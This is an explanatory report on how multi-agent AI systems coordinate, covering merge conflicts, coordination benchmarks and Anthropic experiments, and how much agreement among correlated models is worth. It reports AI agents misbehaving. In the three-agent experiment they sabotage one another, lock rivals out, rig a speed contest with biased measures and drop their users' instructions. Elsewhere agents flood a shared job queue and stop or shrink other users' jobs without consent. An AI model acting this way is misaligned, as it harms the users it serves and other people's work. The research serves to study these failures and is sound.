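Two agents can receive every instruction intact and still produce work that doesn't fit together. Suppose the buyer's agents share a spreadsheet that gives the company's debt as $40 million. The debt worker finds a further loan of $5 million, and the cash-flow worker finds a repayment of $3 million. Both read the cell while it contains 40. The debt worker writes 45, and a minute later the cash-flow worker writes 37. The total should be 42, but the second entry overwrote the first, so the report omits the new loan.

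The cash-flow worker had an out-of-date view of the shared work. Contradictions have three other common causes. Agents can make different unstated assumptions, for example if one values unsold ovens at what they cost to make and another at what they should sell for. Their instructions can conflict, as when the buyer's lawyer tells one agent to keep every draft and the buyer's accountant tells another to delete the old ones. Or agents can compete for a limited resource, such as a budget, a calendar or computing time, when each request is reasonable but they can't all be met.

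These causes need different remedies. If the cash-flow worker had reread the cell just before writing, it would have found 45 and written 42. Rereading would not help with the drafts, because the two agents would still have incompatible orders.

### Two edits to one line, and a change from dollars to cents

Contradictions are easiest to study in software, because programmers have tools for combining parallel work. Each agent edits its own copy of the program, and a tool such as Git merges the copies. The tool compares the two new versions with their common ancestor, called the base (*Merge-Bench*, 2026). It combines edits that don't overlap, but if both versions changed the same part, it reports a conflict and shows the two texts side by side.

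Suppose one line of an online shop's program sets free delivery for items over $50. One agent changes the 50 to 40, and another changes it to 60. This is a textual conflict, which is hard to miss because the merging tool stops at that line and somebody has to choose.

A change of units is harder to catch. The same program has a function, `get_price`, that returns a price in dollars, so a pan costs 19.99. Agent A changes the function to return whole cents, 1999, and corrects every existing line that uses it. Agent B, working from the old copy, writes the delivery rule in a new file:

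delivery is free if `get_price(item)` > 50

A's tests check that the pan costs 1999 cents, and B's tests check that a $19.99 pan does not get free delivery. Both sets pass. The edits are in different files, so the tool merges them without a warning. The combined program compares 1999 with 50, so the shop now delivers the pan free, along with everything else that costs more than 50 cents.

The combined program also runs without an error, since dollars and cents are both just numbers. If A had instead made the function require a second input, such as the currency, B's call would have caused an error. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes textual conflicts from build conflicts, where the merged program won't compile, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but its parts rely on contradictory assumptions.

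Rerunning B's tests on the merged program would reveal the mistake if they call the real `get_price`. But programmers often replace such a function in tests with a stand-in that returns a fixed value. If the stand-in returns 19.99, B's tests will still pass.

Reading the original code carefully doesn't always help either. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent makes a shop's program faster by storing prices it has already looked up, and changes the existing update function to clear the stored copy. Another agent adds a way to update many prices at once, directly in the database. Its code doesn't clear the stored copy, because the code it started from didn't have one. When the new bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100.

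Merging tools also raise false alarms. *MergirafSemi* (2026) describes two developers who add unrelated functions at the same place in a file. A line-based tool reports a conflict, though both functions could stay.

### How often coding agents conflict

On GitHub, the main site for shared code, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project can accept or reject. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in 2,807 projects. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time. They then took one pair of simultaneous pull requests from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two requests in each pair. They could evaluate 716 pairs. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of the pairs from different products.

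Over half of the conflicts were different edits to the same part of a file. In 26.8% of conflicts, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15.1% both had created the same file with different contents. So the agents often disagreed about which files the project should contain.

The same researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), they compared mixed-product and same-product pairs within the same 60 projects. Mixed pairs conflicted in 26 projects and same-product pairs in 17, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

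Their second study also found that 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%) arose between pull requests that had no edited file in common. This can happen when agents start from different versions of the project. Suppose one agent copies the project on Monday and another on Thursday. Thursday's copy includes everything the project accepted in between. The merge tool compares both agents' versions with Monday's copy, so it counts those accepted changes as the second agent's, and they may overlap with the first agent's edits. Subramanian and colleagues managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. At least 29% of the 167 conflicts therefore disappeared once both agents' edits started from the same version.

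For a larger dataset, *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the main versions of their projects and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. They left out pull requests that projects had already accepted, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower. Larger changes conflicted more often. About 10% of the smallest changes, with a median of two lines, had conflicts, but the rate was already close to 30% at a median of 25 lines.

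Hidden conflicts are harder to count because someone has to run the right test to find them. Xia, Wu and Park ran the same tests on two patches (sets of code changes) separately and then combined, and counted only failures that appeared only in the combination. They built 36 tasks around 12 real functions in Django, a widely used web framework. In each task, a script changed a function's name, its required inputs or the type of result it returned, while an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The patches merged without a textual conflict, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

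That 97% comes from tasks that required the agent to use the function that was changing, so it doesn't estimate how often hidden conflicts happen in general. On 417 pairs of real Django pull requests, Xia and colleagues found a hidden conflict in only one of 834 runs. But human reviewers may already have made those changes compatible, so the rate is probably higher for unreviewed work. The researchers had at first seen many more failures, until they noticed that they had run more tests on the combined patches than on the separate ones.

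A short message telling the agent about the other, finished change prevented the constructed conflict in 82% of runs. The researchers generated the message from the script, so it was complete and correct, which messages between busy agents often aren't.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let agents write their own messages. Each of its 652 tasks gave two agents one new feature apiece to build in the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that coding agents lose nearly half their capability when paired.

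Messages considerably reduced textual conflicts but did not raise the success rate. The agents sent vague, late or wrong messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing. They seem to have learned to edit different lines without agreeing on how the two features should work together.

### Teams of up to 80 agents building a game

Anthropic's game-building experiment used much larger teams of 10 to 80 agents, which shared a forum and a code repository and had 12 hours to write a fantasy game. The share of proposed changes that ended up in the game fell as teams grew, steeply so for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running these two models often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes.

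Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by keeping to separate files, and only Sonnet 5 managed without doing so. Anthropic measured how much each agent shared as follows:

1. For each file an agent worked on, take the proportion that other agents wrote.
2. Average these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more of the code itself.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a score of (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. A score of zero means the agent never touched a file anyone else worked on.

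Agents that keep to separate files avoid textual conflicts but can still create hidden ones, as the delivery rule shows. They also can't make improvements to a game that require changes throughout the program. All the teams produced games that did not run at human speed and had interfaces that were hard to understand.

Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, one prescribed roles such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and one made a single agent the chief executive and had the others take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. Evidently, two programmers can have titles and still not know which of them has the current version of a file. A different kind of leader did help in another experiment, described below.

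### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the game experiment, the agents all had the same goal. Anthropic also tested three agents with conflicting instructions. Each had four hours to rewrite the same Python program in a different language from the other two. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times for each of several Claude models.

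Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. In fact, each was only following its instructions. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, where one agent locked the others out
- passivity, where all but one agent gave up
- truce, where all three agreed on a way to stop
- no settlement within the four hours

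With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or without a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so they may do real damage before a truce.

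A truce can't give all three users what they asked for, either. In many successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest over which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions. This ended the fighting, but nobody had asked the users whether speed was their priority.

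### A flooded job queue

Agents can also get in each other's way without touching each other's work. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The ratio exaggerates the number of jobs that failed, because an agent that sends 30 requests a second is mostly repeating itself. It does show how much effort went into competing for places. An agent can get more places by repeating its request. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it gets 30/39 of the places, or 77%. Once all ten have switched, each is back to a tenth, but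 the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

Copies of one model are likely to think of the same trick, and may do so at nearly the same moment, whereas people in a queue might not all think of it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this depends on their instructions and on how much the model tends to cooperate.

Economists call the overuse of a shared resource the tragedy of the commons. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) lists it among five classic ways that groups fail even though each member acts sensibly. Anthropic had observed four of the five in its own teams, which ranged from a few agents to thousands.

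### When each user has an agent

Several people often share a resource, each with their own agent. In *Worse Together*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone. They wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models, usually running each scenario 20 times. The users had different goals, but reasonable compromises existed.

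In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget for overnight jobs. In one scenario there, four researchers wanted to run jobs that needed 288 million tokens in total, but the budget was 100 million. In the second environment, four programmers wanted their repairs merged before a release, but there wasn't time to merge them all. The third was a fully booked clinic, where giving an urgent patient an appointment meant moving somebody else's. In the fourth, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

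The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in teams whose agents could message each other. The scores are percentages of the best possible result, except in the clinic, where they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
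| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group order or trip | Honoured the request about twice as often as teams | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Under the token budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score measures the total value of finished work, not whether every user was treated fairly.

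Adding an agent to lead the others, with no jobs of its own, improved results at every team size. When the leader was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not. The chief executive in the game experiment made little difference, possibly because it had no comparable ranking. Appointing a leader also raises the question of who should have authority over whom.

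Under the release deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. Sonnet 5 agents needed both that order and an instruction to drop the last repair. In both environments, the agents seem to have lacked a shared ranking, which none of them could work out from its own user's request.

At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In one version, each urgent patient's details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day or, with Sonnet 5, offered something other than an appointment. New instructions told agents to avoid these mistakes, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised success from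 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both results beat the single agent's, though the same instructions would presumably help a single agent too.

Messages did not always help. Opus 5 agents at the clinic had an 81.0% success rate when they could not message each other, compared with 69.5% when they could. Even without messages, they could still read shared patient notes. In the token-budget environment, where agents had no such notes, Opus 5 teams without messages achieved only 7% of the best possible result.

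The group orders failed mainly because agents acted on out-of-date information. In 94–99% of completed team orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47–67% of cases. The agents honoured 56–68% of the requests they had in context and 19–36% of those they didn't.

Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies by rerunning orders that had failed. Such a test also needs reruns without the remedy for comparison, because some orders succeed the second time by luck.

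| Rerun of failed group orders | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

A leader helped with the token budget but not with this problem, because it could place the order without reading the request, just as any other agent could.

Even when a special request was in their context, agents ignored it about a third of the time or more. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that contradicted the request, such as removing the item the person had asked for. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude runs. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, including those in its own runs, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

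The team plans to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, leaving out the three about the release deadline. Running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few researchers will be able to repeat the tests often. Outside a test, users can't always share a single agent, for example when they work for different companies and don't want one agent to read all their files.

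### What newer models do better

Newer Claude models abandon fewer of their changes to shared code and more often settle conflicts over incompatible orders. Progress on building compatible features is less clear. *Relic* (2026) reports results on 47 pairs of features for Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models in the original CooperBench study. One agent completed 26 pairs and two ordinary peers completed 13, so working together still halved the success rate. Two peers organised by *Relic*'s own method completed 28. That is too close to 26 to show an advantage over one agent, but it suggests that much of the loss came from how the agents worked together, not from a fixed limit of the model.

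Larger teams are harder to coordinate, though performance drops less with stronger models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which uses simulated physical tasks, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable, while a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. But teams of Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, still reached less than half of the single agent's score with the token budget.

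A model that coordinates well on one task may not do so on another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would use a shared store to coordinate without being told to. GPT-6 Astra agents did so in all 50 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, also did so in 50 out of 50 in a repeat of the test. Sonnet 5, the best team member in Anthropic's game experiment, did so in only 4. The models differed mainly in whether the agents wrote anything in the store, and less in whether they read what was there.

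## How much does agreement among agents tell us?

The buyer's five agents, asked separately, all answer that the kitchen equipment maker can pay its debts. Their agreement could be much stronger evidence than a single agent's answer, but it may add very little if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the favourable case in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns a choice between two answers, such as guilty or innocent, which a group makes by majority vote. The simplest version sets two conditions:

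- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half.
- Independence: once we know the right answer, learning that one voter got it wrong tells us nothing about whether another did.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

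chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Consider a group that decides by majority vote, where each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is 0.7, a group of three is right 78% of the time, a group of nine 90%, and a group of 101 more than 99.99%. If *p* is only 0.4, a group of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more voters makes the group worse.

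In *Jury Theorems*, a chapter in a philosophy handbook, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. They attribute the further conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises. They also see a tension between the theorems' two conditions, that voters are competent and that their errors are independent. Voters usually become competent through good evidence, and voters with the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

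### What three matching answers are worth

The theorem gives the chance that a vote will come out right. The buyer already has the votes and wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. This is easiest to work out with odds.

Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. It is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. If the odds start even, one yes makes them 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. Each further independent yes multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three make them 343 to 27, or about 93%. If the three agents are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 70%.

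The starting odds matter too. If only one company in ten in this position can pay its debts, three independent yeses raise the probability to just 59%, and three yeses from identical copies raise it to 21%.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for *k* independent advisers who all agree:

chance that they are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

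When independent advisers disagree, opposing votes cancel, so only the margin counts. If 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both agreed.

Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, but that doesn't make them independent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. When three copies agree, they are probably either all right on an easy question or all wrong on a misleading one. Their shared answer is right about 75% of the time, compared with 93% if the copies were independent and each right 70% of the time.

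Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) state in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that as the number of copies of a model grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often to that question, right or wrong. They tested this with 13 small open models in teams of up to 30. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting captured almost none of that difference. The scores were low because the models mostly had to answer before reasoning. Averaging rough numerical estimates reduced the typical error by only about 6%, because about 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated in every sample.

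### Why separate agents make the same mistakes

Agents' errors are correlated when the agents get the same items wrong more often than chance would produce. This can have several causes at once. Developers train models on overlapping text with similar methods. Agents may receive the same misleadingly worded prompt or rely on the same source. Some questions are also hard for all agents.

The last cause can produce shared errors even when people work separately. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on a common safety technique, in which several teams write the same program and the computer takes a vote among the results. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable, failing on average fewer than once in a thousand inputs.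 But at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, many times more than would be expected if they failed independently, and on some inputs as many as eight failed. The students had not copied from each other, but parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

Language models have much more in common than those students did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

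Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing weak models with strong ones will therefore reduce errors, but the models are more likely to share the errors that remain.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, all but one did. The models agreed because the test was flawed. A wrong key makes errors look more correlated than they are, and this probably affects strong models most, because they make few real errors.

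Copies of one model can also converge when there is no right answer. In one example from Anthropic, 18 of the thirty agents that started a game together chose the same name for their working copy of the code. In another, agents had to write short stories on any subject, and several of them, in separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a team's members each had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can translate its own code, even though they could have compared plans first. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

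None of these choices was an error in itself. But if dozens of agents independently pick the same title when they could have picked almost any other, their agreement on a yes-or-no question about a company's debts is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a group of votes. Leslie Kish described it in 1965 for surveys. Suppose *k* voters each have errors with the same variance *v*, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two voters always err on the same items. The variance of the average vote is

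*v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For *n* independent voters it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that would do as well:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Average correlation *r* | 3 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
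| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from nine agents to a hundred adds about a third of a vote.

The effective number is a useful summary, but you can't use it to predict exactly how often a majority will be right. That also depends on how often three or more voters fail together, which correlations between pairs don't determine. Estimating *r* requires questions with known answers. The buyer could, for example, give the agents old accounts of companies that later did or didn't default.

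### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

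The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine judges who made the same kinds of error at the same rates but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. The simulation predicted more than 99.9%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair was expected.

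Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little. Each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Having the judges reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but every judge received the same new wording, so this doesn't show what would happen if each had a different prompt.

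### Are the judges wrong, or are the questions ambiguous?

The labels are a weak point because people often disagreed about them. If 49 people call a pair neutral and 47 call it a contradiction, Kohli's method counts "contradiction" as an error, though it is hardly a mistake. If all nine judges give that answer, the method counts nine errors at once. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Of the 51 pairs on which every judge was marked wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third and only 5 in the least ambiguous third.

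One of Kohli's answers to this is a comparison with human panels, which had an effective number of 5.79 on the same sentences. On two similar collections, the human panels had effective numbers of 4.78 and 4.03, while the models reached 2.35 and 2.48. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't make every kind of voter err together. But Kohli estimated the human figures by drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each item, rather than following the same ten people through the test. The same pool also defined the right answers, so if language models share a defensible reading that most people don't, the comparison still counts it as a shared error.

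The 179 pairs where people largely agreed are better evidence. On those, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes, slightly more than before but still far from nine. Kohli also tried RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. The effective number of votes there was 1.99.

The estimate of the number of effective votes is therefore well supported, but the estimate of the loss of accuracy is less certain. On RewardBench the panel was right 92.7% of the time, 6.8 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges. On the ambiguous sentences the gap was 22 points. The RewardBench gap is smaller partly because accurate judges leave less room for a loss, but 22 points is still probably too high an estimate for questions with clear answers.

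### Colombian law and American shares

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time.

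The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, and almost ten points better than their average of 74.6%. A user who has no test results and might otherwise pick one at random would gain a lot from the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for its claim that the models collectively "know" nearly all the answers, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

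Forecasts can be even more correlated than legal answers. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. In calm markets, when all three models made a call, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time. The correlation of their errors was 0.96, so the three models were worth only 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

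This is a small study by one author. Models that nearly always say "buy" are bound to be right and wrong together, but a shared bias produces agreement in just this way. If every model the buyer consults tends to be optimistic about companies, their unanimous yes mostly reflects that optimism.

### What remains however many agents vote

Repeated answers from one model are less independent than answers from several models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. For repeated answers from the same model, the median error correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three of them brought almost no improvement. For open models from different families, the median was about 0.6. This figure isn't directly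 comparable with Kohli's 0.391 because it estimates the correlation between underlying tendencies to err, which usually gives higher values.

In Li and Hai's model, some error remains even with an unlimited number of voters:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *p* is the accuracy of one voter and ρ is the correlation on their measure. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, adding voters can lower the group's error rate from 20% to about 14%, but no further. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same limit even for the best possible way of combining the votes.

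In one example, variety mattered more than accuracy. Four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, got a medical question right because three of them outvoted the one that was wrong. A group of stronger models, averaging 81%, got the same question wrong because most of the GPT models in it made the same mistake. This case was chosen to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often a more varied group does better.

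### When agreement is good evidence

Even with correlated errors, agreement usually makes an answer more likely to be right. Kohli's judges were each right about 68% of the time, but when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Three equally accurate, independent judges would be right about as often when they agreed on a two-way question. When at least one of the nine disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so disagreement can still help a user decide which answers to check first.

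Unanimity is less reassuring when it happens too often. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, twenty independent agents that are each right 90% of the time will have two or more dissenters in about 61% of votes. If the buyer asks twenty agents many difficult questions and they almost never disagree, the most likely explanation is that they share their errors.

Matching answers are the strongest evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of solving a problem, and whether one succeeds doesn't affect the other. Both are right 9% of the time and both are wrong 49% of the time. If the answer is a long number and two wrong answers match only 1% of the time, a matching pair is right about 95% of the time. If wrong answers match 60% of the time, as they did on Helm, a matching pair is right only 23% of the time, which is less often than a single agent.

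In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer questions separately. The models never all gave the same wrong answer on two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten options per question.

The same study compared agreement between models with agreement among repeated answers from one model. For each problem, both methods chose from the same 12 candidate solutions, all written by one model. On the 2024 competition problems, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and the answer supported by a panel of different models was right 56.7% of the time. That was the highest score possible, because the other problems had no correct candidate. The difference is only six problems, but the panel also led on 674 olympiad problems,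 72.6% to 65.4%. On the science questions, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

Different inputs can help even when the model is the same. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings, in three set-ups with different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each set-up's errors were ones that neither of the others made, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single set-up.

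### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

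The researchers gave each move to new agents, which saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-mini, voted until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If there is only one rival answer, a move chosen by a lead of *k* votes is as likely to be right as a unanimous answer from *k* independent advisers. With one error in a thousand votes, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion moves. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is then about 99.9%, compared with about 35% for a lead of two. In the actual run, the agents made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

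The calculation holds only if errors rarely coincide, so the researchers checked for this first. In two separate runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step had an error both times. They also found that very long or badly formatted responses were wrong more often and that their errors coincided more often, so the system discarded these responses and asked again. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

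The puzzle was well suited to voting because the researchers supplied a correct strategy, the right move was nearly always the most common answer, and software could easily tell whether two answers were the same. If the strategy had been wrong, every agent would have followed it, and they would have agreed on one wrong move after another.

For some parts of the finance report, such as copying a figure from a table or adding up a column, a vote among several agents will catch most random slips. A vote is less reliable on whether the company can pay its debts, because there are only two possible answers and the agents can easily make the same mistake. If all five agents work from the summary that omits the loan guarantee, adding five more with the same summary won't reveal it. The buyer would probably learn more if one agent read the original accounts, another read the loan agreements, and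 neither saw the other's answer before giving its own, since seeing it would make their answers less independent.

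## Does discussion between agents correct errors or only produce agreement?

An agent that never sees the others' answers can't copy their mistakes, but it can't point them out either. Suppose four of the buyer's five agents say that the kitchen equipment maker can pay its debts, and the fifth says it can't, because it has read about the loan guarantee. A vote would produce the wrong answer, four to one. In a debate, the fifth agent could persuade the other four, but they could also persuade it to change its answer.

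### The first debates

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that many later studies follow. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to update its own response, and this step can be repeated. In one example, the agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered 595. The other first answered 225, changed its answer to 560 after the first exchange, and reached 595 a round later, when it wrote that it agreed with the first agent.

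Three debating agents, running on an early ChatGPT model, got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On school mathematics, the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%. That four-point lead over voting is within the margin of error, and the debaters also wrote more answers than the voters. But in some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which could not have happened by voting on the initial answers.

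Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were "agreeable", perhaps because developers train models on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Agreeableness makes the treasure-chest transcript hard to interpret, because the second agent's last message would look much the same whether it had found its slip or given in.

### Why accuracy can stay level

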